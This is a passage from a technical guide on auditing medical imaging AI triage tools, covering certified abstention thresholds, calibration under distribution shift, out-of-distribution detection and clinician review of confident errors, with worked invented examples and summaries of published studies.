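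Each further drop in missed emergencies takes more extra reads than the last. Compared with a tool that clears every unflagged scan, the first 1,075 extra reads catch 20 more emergencies, or one per 54 reads. The next 2,000 catch one per 111, and the 2,000 after that catch one per 250, which exceeds the limit of 200. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) relates this to Chow's result that the slope of the curve of errors against deferrals equals the threshold for deferring a case.

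The rule requires true probabilities, but a tool supplies estimates. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) therefore considers the rule unsuitable for estimated scores, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. However, the tool only has to place each scan on the correct side of the limit. Estimating a true risk of 0.01% as 0.1% makes no difference because both are below the limit, but estimating 0.9% as 0.4% puts the scan on the wrong side. The auditor should therefore concentrate the calibration test on scores near the limit.

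The simple derivation also assumes that the person who reads the scan never misses an emergency. If the reader missed 10% of them, a read would prevent only 90% of the expected loss, and the limit would rise slightly to 0.56%.

### Certifying a threshold on local cases

A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so by luck, especially if someone tried many thresholds and kept the one with the best result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests on labelled cases. For a triage tool, the procedure works like this:

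1. The hospital sets a tolerance for selective risk, here 0.5%, and the probability it will accept of certifying a threshold that breaches it, here 5%.
2. The auditor lists candidate thresholds and counts the cleared scans, n, and the errors among them, k, at each one.
3. For each threshold, the auditor calculates the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were exactly 0.5%. This is the p-value, P(Bin(n, 0.005) ≤ k).
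4. The auditor corrects for testing several thresholds. One way is to divide the 5% by their number. Another is to fix an order in advance, test the strictest threshold first and stop at the first failure.
5. The hospital uses the passing threshold with the highest coverage. If none passes, the tool gets no threshold.

The coverage at the chosen threshold is the certified coverage, which is zero if no threshold passes. If the 10,000 invented X-rays were the hospital's labelled sample, the tests would give:

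| Threshold | Errors expected at a risk of 0.5% | Errors found | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 20 | 4 | 0.00002 | Pass |
| 99.5% | 30 | 12 | 0.0002 | Pass |
| 99% | 40 | 30 | 0.06 | Fail |

The 99% threshold fails even though its observed risk of 0.375% is below the tolerance. If the true risk were 0.5%, a sample of this size would show 30 or fewer errors about 6% of the time, slightly more often than the hospital accepts. The certified coverage is 60%.

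Strict tolerances need many cases even when the tool makes no mistakes. The auditor needs 598 cleared scans with no errors to certify a single threshold at a tolerance of 0.5% with 95% confidence. At a tolerance of 5%, 59 would be enough.

The method assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from the same population as the future cases, but it assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is. The guarantee covers the average error over cleared cases, not any particular patient. It also doesn't limit the share of urgent patients the tool clears, unless the auditor tests that too.

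Learn-then-Test can test several limits at once by using the largest p-value at each threshold. If the hospital also required that the tool clear fewer than 5% of urgent patients, the 99.5% threshold would pass because the tool cleared only 12 of 500 (p = 0.003). The 99% threshold would fail because the tool cleared 6%, which exceeds the limit.

### Sorting scans into three groups

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applies Learn-then-Test to head CT scans. It sets two thresholds on a model's estimated probability of a serious abnormality. Scans above the upper threshold go into a high-risk group, and scans below the lower one go into a low-risk group. The model abstains on the scans in between.

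The upper threshold guarantees a minimum positive predictive value in the high-risk group, and the lower threshold guarantees a minimum negative predictive value in the low-risk group. Both guarantees assume that the calibration scans and future scans are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of scanner or patient population between calibration and use would break this assumption. For both guarantees to hold together, a hospital has to divide the permitted chance of failure between them.

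The researchers calibrated the thresholds on 3,000 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, part of a set of 9,122, and tested them on the rest, using labels extracted from radiology reports. With targets of 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value, the model abstained on 14% of scans. A single threshold with the same negative predictive value would have produced 233 false positives, while the two thresholds together produced 8. Part of the reduction comes from moving doubtful scans into the uncertain group, which a person still has to sort.

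On a second set of 827 scans, carefully labelled by a senior neuroradiologist, the negative predictive value fell below its target. The researchers attribute this to the calibration data, which contained more negatives because report-based labels are more likely to overlook an abnormality. If so, the low-risk group would seem safer during calibration than it is. A hospital that takes its labels from old reports could therefore approve a threshold at which the tool misses abnormalities that the reports also missed.

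A negative predictive value of 95% also allows 1 in 20 scans in the low-risk group to be abnormal, ten times the limit from the cost rule above. If 5% of scans were urgent, a tool could meet the target by clearing every scan. Jessica (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, warns that such guarantees easily lose their nuance when people describe them to clinicians, as happened with p-values.

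### What medical vision-language models can certify

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how many answers from general-purpose VLMs a hospital could accept without review, given a certain number of labelled questions. They tested five models with openly available weights on three public question sets:

- SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. The models answered 60.9% correctly on average.
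- GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from more than forty clinical tasks. Average accuracy was 47.2%.
- PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images, with an average accuracy of 39.5%.

The researchers compared nine confidence scores. Two came from token probabilities, three from further prompts, and four from probes of the models' internal states. These probes were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, without any medical labels.

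The researchers used half of each question set for calibration and the other half for testing. They tried 100 thresholds per score, required a 95% chance that the certificate was valid, and set tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5%. They describe these tolerances as illustrations, not clinically acceptable error rates.

When a single threshold was used for all five models at the 20% tolerance, the best score certified 11.5% of SLAKE answers and 7.1% of GMAI-MMBench answers. No score certified any answers on PATH-VQA. Neither calibration error nor AUROC, the usual measures, predicted these results. A probe called InternalInspector had the lowest calibration error on SLAKE, 3.1%, but certified only 7.6% of answers. On GMAI-MMBench, a probe called BICR and the average token entropy had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but certified 2.1% and 7.1% of answers. Certified coverage depends on how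 many errors are among the most confident answers, while AUROC and calibration error average over all answers.

The pooled figure can be far too pessimistic for a single model, which is what a hospital normally deploys. The table shows certified coverage on SLAKE at the 20% tolerance. "Ready-made" scores had no medical training, and the adapted BICR probe was trained on some of the local labels.

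| Model | Accuracy | Best ready-made score | BICR, ready-made | BICR, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All five pooled | 60.9% | 11.5% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

The two BICR columns show averages over five samples of 1,000 labelled questions. The researchers used all 1,000 to certify the threshold for the ready-made version. For the adapted version, they trained a new probe on 500 and certified its threshold on the other 500. Pooled coverage rose from 6.8% with the ready-made version to 37.6% with the adapted one. On PATH-VQA, where no ready-made score had certified any coverage, the same approach certified 11.4% with 2,500 labelled questions.

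With fewer labels, using some for training can reduce the share of answers certified. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, the ready-made BICR certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and the adapted one only 5.1%, because training left only 250 questions to certify the threshold. With 250 questions or fewer, no pooled threshold passed on any of the three sets. A hospital can try both methods on the same labels at little extra cost, since labelling is the expensive part.

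Stricter tolerances gave much worse results. At 10%, no pooled threshold passed when the researchers split the labels evenly, and the best single-model result was 26.9%, for InternVL3.5-14B on SLAKE after adaptation. At 5%, no threshold passed in any of 462 combinations. Under the statistical bound they used, certifying a single model at 5% would have required at least 168 accepted answers without an error. More accurate models might do better, but a certificate applies only to the model and score the auditor tested.

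Thresholds set without certification often let the error rate exceed 20%. When the researchers chose the most permissive threshold with an error rate of at most 20% on the calibration questions, the error rate on the test questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With certified thresholds, this happened in 1 of 210 cases, with an error rate of 20.3%. When the researchers accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, the error rate for BICR and InternalInspector exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 cases and reached 72.3% in one of them.

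The certified answers were also unrepresentative of the full set of questions. In a separate analysis, Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted question types by the harm an error could do. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of SLAKE but only 5.3% of the answers that BICR could accept at a 20% error rate. Counting the highest-harm questions nine times as heavily as the lowest-harm ones reduced the share of work BICR could take over from 34.6% to 19.9%. On GMAI-MMBench, the effect was reversed for several scores because the models were better at diagnosis than at judging image quality. A language model drafted the harm levels, and no clinician had checked them.

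Some of the adapted probe's improvement may depend little on the images. A simple classifier given only the question and its category ranked SLAKE answers better than the ready-made BICR did (AUROC 0.786 against 0.695), presumably because some types of question are easier than others. The classifier also certified 13.3% of answers. When a triage tool is used to answer the same question about every scan, the question cannot help predict which answers are correct, so certified coverage on a mixed question set may overstate what the tool could achieve in use.

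The researchers also replaced GMAI-MMBench images with three unrelated photographs and examined the answers that stayed the same. Those answers were less accurate, but none of the probes was significantly less confident about them, even after adaptation. Only P(true), the model's check of its own answer, fell significantly. A certificate limits how often accepted answers are wrong, but doesn't show that the model used the image.

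GPT-5-mini graded the answers. It agreed with a non-clinician human annotator on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers. In nearly all its errors, it rejected an answer the annotator had accepted, which would make the certified coverage slightly too low.

### Why answers about one image are not independent

The statistical tests above treat each answer as independent evidence. Suppose a hospital asks the tool ten questions about each of 100 scans. The tool may get all ten wrong on a blurred scan and all ten right on a clear one. In the extreme case where this happens with every scan, the 1,000 answers contain no more information about how the tool will perform on new scans than 100 would. A test that counts them as 1,000 independent answers then gives a margin of error about a third as wide as it should be.

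Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the effect on SLAKE, where five models answered every question and each image had 11.6 questions on average. They certified the ready-made BICR score in three ways, at the same tolerance of 20%:

| Counted as independent | Certified coverage |
|---|---|
| Each model's answer | 26.9% |
| Each question | 6.0% |
| Each image | 0% |

The first threshold had an average error rate per question of 20.9% on the test questions, above the limit it was supposed to guarantee. The second threshold had an error rate of 9.1%.

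Even the second certificate holds only for new questions about the same images, because every SLAKE image appeared in both halves of the data. A certificate for unseen images should count images instead of questions, and SLAKE has only 180 images. The adapted BICR probe still certified 30.6% of answers when the researchers counted images, compared with 37.6% when they counted questions.

Hospital data has the same structure. One patient may have several scans, one CT scan has many slices, and one tool may check each scan for eleven findings. If patients return for follow-up, the auditor should count patients rather than scans, because whatever made a patient's first scan hard to read often affects the next one too. All of a patient's scans should also go in the same set, either calibration or testing.

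### The cost of abstaining

Someone needs to look at every case the tool abstains on. The invented tool abstains on 1,075 scans at the 99% threshold and on 3,075 at 99.5%. If a quick look took three minutes, the 2,000 additional scans would take 100 hours of staff time. That is worthwhile under the cost rule because it finds 18 more emergencies. But the urgent share of the deferred list falls from 1.9% (20 of 1,075 scans) to 1.2%. Unless someone reads the longer list faster, the urgent patients on it wait longer.

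A department may not have those 100 hours. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the share of deferred cases below a fixed limit. Another version sets separate limits for the positive and negative classes. A limit on deferrals can conflict with a limit on risk. If the department could review only 2,000 deferred scans, the invented tool would have to clear some scans whose risk is above the 0.5% limit. The hospital would then have to add staff, accept more misses or stop using the tool to clear scans.

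Deferred cases also tend to be harder than average. *Act or Defer* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, accounts for this with a method called StratCP. The software first selects a group of patients among whom the expected share of wrong predictions stays within a set limit, such as 5%. For each remaining patient, it lists the plausible diagnoses. It calibrates these lists only on past cases it would also have deferred, so that they contain the correct diagnosis for, say, 95% of deferred patients.

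In a test on eye images with 39 possible conditions, StratCP selected 119.2 patients on average, with 4.8% of predictions wrong, while a standard conformal method selected 97.5, with 4.0% wrong. For deferred cases, a list of possible conditions could give staff a starting point, but they still have to make the decision. An auditor who estimates staff workload from average reading times will probably underestimate it, and staff may make errors at a higher rate on deferred cases than on ordinary ones.

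A tool that defers every case never clears an emergency, but it is useless because it saves staff no work. Its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which software may display as 0%, so the auditor has to report coverage with every selective risk. The auditor also has to give both figures separately for each urgency level and scanner, because the tool may abstain on nearly all bedside X-rays and hardly any others.

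The hospital also has to decide where deferred scans go. If they keep their place in order of arrival, abstaining does those patients little harm beyond the wait while staff open flagged scans first. If the software moves them to a separate list, someone has to be responsible for it at night and at weekends. The auditor should measure how long urgent scans on that list wait for a reader and compare this with the wait before the hospital introduced the tool.

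## Testing under changed patients, scanners and questions

The calibration curves and certified thresholds described so far hold only for cases like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones a tool meets in use. It comes in several kinds:

| What changes | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A tool developed on adults receives chest X-rays of children | Both disease and a healthy chest can look different |
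| Prevalence | A tool moves from an emergency department to an outpatient clinic | Urgent scans look the same but are rarer |
| Equipment | An eye clinic buys an ultrawide-field camera | The same disease produces a different image |
| Definitions | A hospital stops treating small pneumothoraces as urgent | Scans and scores stay the same, but some right answers become wrong |
| Purpose | Someone sends a knee X-ray to a chest tool | None of the tool's answers applies |

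Moving a triage tool to a new clinical setting usually combines several of these changes. For example, outpatients are healthier than emergency patients, and fewer of them need a bedside X-ray.

### When urgent cases become rarer

Prevalence is the only one of these changes that an auditor can work out on paper. Suppose the invented tool keeps its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, but the share of urgent X-rays falls from 5% to 1%. For 10,000 X-rays, the results would be:

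| | 5% urgent | 1% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent X-rays flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Non-urgent X-rays flagged | 475 of 9,500 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are right | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Urgent share of unflagged X-rays | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| Accuracy | 94.75% | 94.95% |

More than five in six flags are now false alarms, although accuracy has risen slightly.

The correction uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If π₁ is the old share of urgent cases and π₂ the new one, then

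new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)].

When prevalence falls from 5% to 1%, the odds of disease are multiplied by 0.192. A flag that was right 48.6% of the time is then right 15.4% of the time, because its odds fall from 0.947 to 0.182. A score of 0.95 that was well calibrated at 5% prevalence should become 0.78. The correction subtracts 1.65 from the logit of every score, which Platt scaling can do but temperature scaling can't.

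The formula assumes that urgent scans look the same in both places, and that non-urgent scans do too. If the clinic's pneumothoraces were smaller and harder to see, sensitivity might fall to 70%. The tool would then miss 30 of the 100 urgent patients instead of 10, and the formula's results would not show this. The formula also carries over any miscalibration in the original scores, and it can't correct scores for cases outside the tool's purpose.

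The hospital also has to know what share of its own scans are urgent. If radiologists label 1,000 scans and find 10 urgent ones, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The share of the tool's flags that are correct could then range from 8% to 25%.

### Why a certified threshold can fail at a new hospital

The guarantee behind a certified threshold depends on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases. If 99 labelled scans and one new scan come from the same population, then before anyone sees the scores, the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, whatever model produced the scores. Conformal methods get their guarantees from this argument. If the new scan comes from a machine that raises scores, that chance falls below 95%.

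The binomial test in Learn then Test has the same limit, because its p-value applies only to the population the labelled cases came from. Labelling more scans from the old hospital makes the estimate more precise, but it provides no evidence about how the tool performs at a hospital with different patients or scanners.

A change in prevalence alone can break the guarantee. At its certified threshold of 99.5%, the invented tool cleared 12 of 500 urgent X-rays and 5,988 of 9,500 non-urgent ones, so its selective risk was 0.20%. Suppose an epidemic raises the urgent share from 5% to 12% and the tool still clears the same fraction of each group. It would then clear about 29 urgent X-rays and 5,547 non-urgent ones per 10,000, and its selective risk would be 0.52%, above the 0.5% tolerance.

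### Calibration on outside image collections

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how far calibration deteriorates under shift in eight contrastive VLMs, four of them general versions of CLIP and four trained on medical images. The study used retinal photographs, microscope images of tissue and chest X-rays. The researchers adapted each model using 16 labelled images per class, then tested it on images from the same collection and from others. The table shows results for six of the 12 combinations of model and image type, without any correction for calibration.

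| Model and image type | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, outside | ECE, same collection | ECE, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69.2% | 32.9% | 0.044 | 0.337 |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 67.5% | 59.5% | 0.039 | 0.151 |
| PLIP, tissue | 85.4% | 52.8% | 0.070 | 0.186 |
| QuiltNet, tissue | 86.7% | 46.5% | 0.062 | 0.282 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 73.6% | 74.6% | 0.078 | 0.090 |
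| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 65.8% | 79.2% | 0.240 | 0.290 |

Calibration error was higher on outside images in all 12 combinations. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on retinal images, calibration error exceeded accuracy, which is possible only if the model was overconfident on at least some of those images.

The accuracy columns are not directly comparable, because the same-collection figures average over every collection of that image type, while the outside figures come from models adapted on one collection and tested on the rest. MedCLIP's apparent improvement may therefore mean only that the outside X-rays were easier. But its confidence matched its accuracy less closely on those X-rays, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this.

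None of the existing corrections worked well both on familiar images and under shift. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared plain adaptation with six corrections, including temperature scaling. One correction, which keeps scores within the range the model produced before adaptation, lowered the error of CLIP ViT-B/16 under shift from 0.337 to 0.158 but raised its error on familiar images from 0.044 to 0.265. Their own training method had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations on familiar images, but in only 4 of 12 under shift.

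The researchers also ranked the methods by calibration error on familiar images and checked whether the ranking held on outside images. In 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and none was significantly positive. With only seven methods to rank, a single comparison could detect only strong agreement, but an average near zero suggests the rankings agreed little overall. With other measures of calibration, some rankings did carry over between similar collections of eye images. A vendor's demonstration that its correction works on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that it will work at another hospital.

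### Diagnoses that fail unnoticed

Under shift, a tool's overall results can stay good while its results for one disease become poor. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) studied conformal methods that return a list of possible diagnoses. They calibrated the lists on HAM10000, a collection of skin images, and aimed for 95% coverage. In this paper, coverage means the percentage of lists that contain the true diagnosis, not the share of cases a tool decides.

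An existing method used with BiomedCLIP met the target on a second collection, ISIC 2019, where 96.4% of its lists contained the true diagnosis. For actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer, only 77.0% did.

The lists can fail for a disease that isn't rare in the original data, and which disease this is can differ from model to model. One method, which gives extra protection to diagnoses that are rare in the calibration collection, reached 95% for every diagnosis in only one of eight combinations of model and outside collection. Akhtar and Tanveer's method, CALCoDe, instead uses held-out images to find diagnoses that the lists often miss, then uses separate images to set a more generous threshold for each. It reached 95% for every diagnosis in all eight combinations.

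The success came largely from long lists. On ISIC 2019, CALCoDe's lists named 6.7 of the seven possible diagnoses on average. On PAD-UFES-20, a collection of ordinary clinical photographs, they named 4.99 of five. A list that names nearly every diagnosis almost certainly includes the right one, but it doesn't help staff set priorities. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that no later correction can restore distinctions that the model's internal representation has lost.

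CALCoDe can also abstain. The researchers set it to pass on about 5% of familiar images, and on the clinical photographs the rate depended almost entirely on the model:

- BiomedCLIP: 83.2%
- PubMedCLIP: 40.3%
- MedSigLIP: 4.2%
- OpenAI's CLIP: 0.9%

The last two abstained less often than they should have on familiar images. Yet a simple classifier given the models' internal features could tell the two collections apart with a balanced accuracy of at least 99% for every model. The features therefore contained information about the change that the abstention rule used poorly.

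### Six outside sets of questions

A generative VLM can face new questions as well as new images. *Separating Capability from Confidence* tests DualRead, a confidence score that uses probes to read a model's internal states just before and just after it answers. The researchers trained the models and probes on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, then tested them on six other sets without refitting. AUROC here measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

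| Question set | Questions | Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy | Qwen3-VL-2B, AUROC | MedGemma-1.5-4B, accuracy | MedGemma-1.5-4B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,061 | 63.9% | 0.952 | 67.7% | 0.947 |
| VQA-RAD | 600 | 45.3% | 0.731 | 49.8% | 0.754 |
| PathVQA | 1,000 | 33.9% | 0.784 | 35.4% | 0.807 |
| PMC-VQA | 1,000 | 51.4% | 0.612 | 49.3% | 0.619 |
| OmniMedVQA | 920 | 70.9% | 0.667 | 70.3% | 0.535 |
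| ReXVQA | 1,000 | 28.3% | 0.520 | 85.0% | 0.546 |
| VQA-Med 2019 | 64 | 66.7% | 0.683 | 62.0% | 0.623 |
| Mean of the six | | 49.4% | 0.666 | 58.6% | 0.647 |

For Qwen, the mean calibration error also rose, from 0.031 on SLAKE to 0.217 on the outside sets.

ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, is the closest to triage. MedGemma answered 85% of them correctly, a higher share than on SLAKE, but its confidence score was barely better than chance at picking out the errors. If a hospital saw the high accuracy and kept the old threshold, the tool's abstentions would give it almost no protection against those errors.

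Even the better results may overstate how useful the score is. On VQA-RAD, Qwen's AUROC was 0.64 for questions with a fixed set of answers and 0.55 for open questions, both lower than the overall 0.73. The overall figure is higher because the model gets open questions wrong far more often and the score partly reflects the type of question. Telling question types apart doesn't help when a tool always uses the same type.

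Scores that need training seem to degrade more when the data change. For Qwen, the AUROC of DualRead, a trained score, fell from 0.95 on SLAKE to 0.73 on VQA-RAD, while the AUROC of agreement across eight repeated answers fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. For MedGemma, DualRead fell from 0.95 to 0.76, while agreement stayed at 0.74. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Inputs the tool was never meant to see

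Ideally, a tool would be less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Ju, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, using contrastive models that chose between two labels, such as "normal" and "pneumonia". They measured confidence with a standard score based on the probability of the best-matching label. In the table, an AUROC of 1 means the model was less confident about every unfamiliar image than about any familiar one, and 0.5 is chance.

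| Model and familiar images | Disease not on the list | Same conditions, different images | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, retina | 0.54 (glaucoma, macular degeneration) | 0.42 (ultrawide-field camera) | 0.76 |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 0.54 (covid-19 pneumonia) | 0.76 (CT scans) | 0.63 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 0.56 (another lung cancer) | 0.40 (colon tissue) | 0.52 |

None of the models reliably detected when a disease was missing from its list. This agrees with the "none of the options" test, in which most models' confidence barely fell when the right answer was removed. QuiltNet was usually more confident about tissue from the wrong organ than about lung tissue, and none of the 11 detection methods separated the two with an AUROC above 0.57.

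Adding detailed descriptions of each disease to the labels raised FLAIR's score for ultrawide-field images from 0.42 to 0.88. For UniMedCLIP, one version of this technique lowered the score for everyday photographs to 0.13, which means the model was more confident about the photograph than about the chest X-ray in 87% of pairs. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models gave all the everyday photographs the same label with high confidence.

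The general-purpose CLIP model separated everyday photographs from medical images almost perfectly, but was no better than chance at classifying the retinal images and chest X-rays. Rejecting everyday photographs is therefore a minimum requirement, and an auditor also needs to test the tool on unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones.

### Running a shift test

The auditor fixes the tool's version, threshold and prompt, then runs these tests without any refitting:

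1. **Held-out sites and scanners.** Use scans from hospitals and scanner models that supplied no training or calibration data, and report each one separately. Compare sensitivity and specificity first, since a change in prevalence alone leaves both unchanged. Give results for each condition as well, because one disease can fail while the total looks fine.
2. **Graded degradation.** Take scans of ordinary quality and add blur, noise or lower contrast in several steps. Every patient appears at every step, so differences in patients can't explain the result. A radiologist marks the step at which the finding is no longer visible.
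3. **Wrong body part or scan type.** Include near misses, such as an abdominal X-ray sent to a chest tool, as well as obvious mistakes.
4. **Missing image.** Repeat the earlier checks for missing and unusable images.
5. **Paediatric cases.** If the tool is only for adults, it should abstain on every child, or the hospital's software should block these cases using the recorded age. If the vendor says it works for children, test each age group separately.
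6. **Changed questions.** For a generative tool, reword the question, reorder the options and switch between a fixed list and a free answer.

The auditor counts how often the tool gives an answer for images outside its purpose. As with certifying a threshold, if the tool answers for none of 59 such images, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 images, again with no answers.

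A tool passes the other tests if it abstains more often as its accuracy falls. The auditor therefore also has to record the answers the tool would have given when it abstained. The table shows results for two invented tools on 1,000 scans at three levels of blur.

| Blur | Error rate if each tool decided every case | Tool A abstains | Tool A, selective risk | Tool B abstains | Tool B, selective risk |
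|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 2.0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Mild | 10% | 25% | 2.4% | 11% | 8.0% |
| Strong | 30% | 80% | 2.5% | 12% | 30.0% |

With a tolerance of 3%, tool A passes. It becomes nearly useless on very blurred scans, but it refers them to a person. Tool B fails because its abstention rate rises far too little. Under strong blur, it is also no more likely to be wrong on the cases it refers than on the ones it decides. The auditor should therefore require the selective risk to stay within the tolerance at every step, in addition to a rise in abstention.

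Neither artificial degradation nor real outside data is enough alone. Blurring a scan isolates one cause, but real scanners differ in ways that blurring doesn't reproduce. Outside collections are realistic, but Sharifdeen and colleagues warn that theirs differ in equipment, patients and prevalence at once, so their results can't show which difference worsened performance.

### What no test can cover, and when to repeat the audit

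An auditor can't test a tool on a disease that doesn't exist yet, but can approximate this by withholding a known disease, as Ju and colleagues did with covid-19 pneumonia. A tool that passes this test may still fail on the next disease. Auditors also can't test future scanner software in advance, and there are too many combinations of patient, machine and disease to try them all. Doctors who come to rely on the tool's quick flags may also start ordering scans for patients they wouldn't have scanned before, which would change the cases the tool receives.

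Some changes should therefore trigger a new audit, or at least part of one:

- **A new model version**, even if the vendor only retrained it on the same data. When Sharifdeen and colleagues repeated training with different random starting points, calibration error on retinal images varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points for BioMedCLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP.
- **A new prompt, list of answers or threshold.** The auditor can rerun the stored test cases.
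- **A new site, scanner, image-processing program or patient group.** This needs newly labelled local cases.
- **A new definition of urgency.** Clinicians relabel the stored cases, and the auditor recalculates the results from the existing scores.
- **A share of urgent cases outside the range the certificate can tolerate.** For the invented tool, the limit is just under 12%.

Some changes are unannounced, so the hospital also has to track how often the tool flags and abstains, separately for each scanner. A sudden jump is a reason to investigate, but a steady rate is only weak evidence that the tool still works as well as before. The invented tool flags 9.25% of X-rays when 5% are urgent. It would flag about the same percentage if the urgent share fell to 1% while the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 8.4%, but only about one flag in ten would be right. To detect this kind of change, radiologists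 have to label a random sample of recent scans at regular intervals, including scans the tool did not flag.

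## Finding confident errors and what clinicians do with them

Abstention does not catch confident errors. Suppose the invented triage tool clears a chest X-ray at 99% confidence, but the X-ray shows an emergency. No rule sends the scan for early human review, so the patient waits until someone reaches the back of the queue. Displaying the tool's confidence doesn't help, because clinicians would see 99%.

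Calibration and certified thresholds concern only how often confident errors happen, but a hospital also needs to know which patients they affect. The 30 urgent patients whom the hypothetical tool cleared at its 99% threshold may have nothing in common, or most of them may have the same condition. The hospital can only find out by having clinicians look at the scans.

### Reviewing every error above the threshold

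The review has six steps:

1. The hospital fixes the threshold, the tool's version and the definition of "urgent" before anyone sees results. Otherwise someone could move the threshold until the worst misses drop out of the review.
2. The auditor collects every error above the threshold.
3. Two clinicians independently decide the true answer for each case without seeing the tool's output. A third decides when they disagree.
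4. The clinicians grade how much harm the error could have done.
5. The auditor looks for clusters, which are groups of errors that share a finding, a device or a type of patient.
6. The hospital enters each cluster in its hazard log, a running list of the known ways a system could hurt patients.

Collecting the errors is the hardest step, because comparing the cleared scans with the radiologists' reports reveals only the emergencies the radiologists noticed. The auditor can find some of the others by checking which patients returned to hospital or died within a month, and by having clinicians reread a random sample of cleared scans.

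A panel that receives only 30 suspected misses will soon guess what they are. The auditor should therefore mix them with, say, 60 scans that the tool seems to have cleared correctly, and remove the original reports from all 90.

A triage tool does harm mostly by delaying care, so the clinicians need a specific delay in mind when they grade each error. They could ask what would probably happen to the patient if someone opened the scan six hours later, a figure taken from the hospital's own waiting times on a busy night. Three grades are enough: death or permanent injury, longer or more intensive treatment, and no lasting effect.

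False alarms can be confident errors too. Of the 600 scans that the invented tool flagged at 95% confidence, 210 were not urgent. These errors usually do less harm, so the clinicians can review a random sample of them.

### The example's 30 confident misses

Suppose the review of the 30 misses finds the clusters below. The clusters and the tool are invented, and each patient appears in only one row.

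| Cluster | Urgent X-rays of this kind | Cleared at 99% | Still cleared at 99.5% | Likely harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free air under the diaphragm | 10 | 5 | 4 | Death or permanent injury |
| Pneumothorax without a chest drain | 40 | 11 | 6 | Death or permanent injury |
| Bedside X-rays from one portable machine | 60 | 8 | 1 | Longer treatment |
| No shared feature | 390 | 6 | 1 | Varies |
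| Total | 500 | 30 | 12 | |

Free air under the diaphragm usually comes from a hole in the stomach or bowel. The tool cleared half the patients with free air, compared with 6% of all urgent patients.

The hospital had already chosen the stricter threshold of 99.5% because of the harm misses can cause. This threshold removes nearly all the errors on X-rays from the portable machine, but only one of the five free-air misses. For free-air misses, the hospital needs a rule that doesn't depend on the tool's confidence, such as never letting the tool clear an X-ray ordered for abdominal pain. If 450 of the 6,000 X-rays cleared at 99.5% were ordered for abdominal pain, this rule would reduce coverage from 60% to 55.5%.

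An auditor who groups 30 errors in enough ways will find a group that looks bad by chance. If the tool cleared 6% of urgent patients whatever their condition, a group of ten would contain two or more misses about 12% of the time. Five or more would occur in only about one in 6,600 such groups, so the free-air cluster is convincing even if the auditor tried 50 groupings. The miss rate for free air remains very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%. The auditor should test weaker clusters on new cases before the hospital acts on them.

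The hazard log entry records the cluster's likely cause, the harm, the number of cases the estimate is based on, the rule that limits the danger and the person responsible for that rule. It should also point to the stored X-rays, so the auditor can test every new version of the tool on them.

### How a dangerous subtype disappears in an average

The second cluster in the table has a real precedent. A chest drain is a tube that lets out the trapped air of a pneumothorax, so a drain on an X-ray shows that someone has already treated the patient. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. A radiologist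 then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set accordingly:

| Pneumothoraces | Share of all pneumothoraces | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
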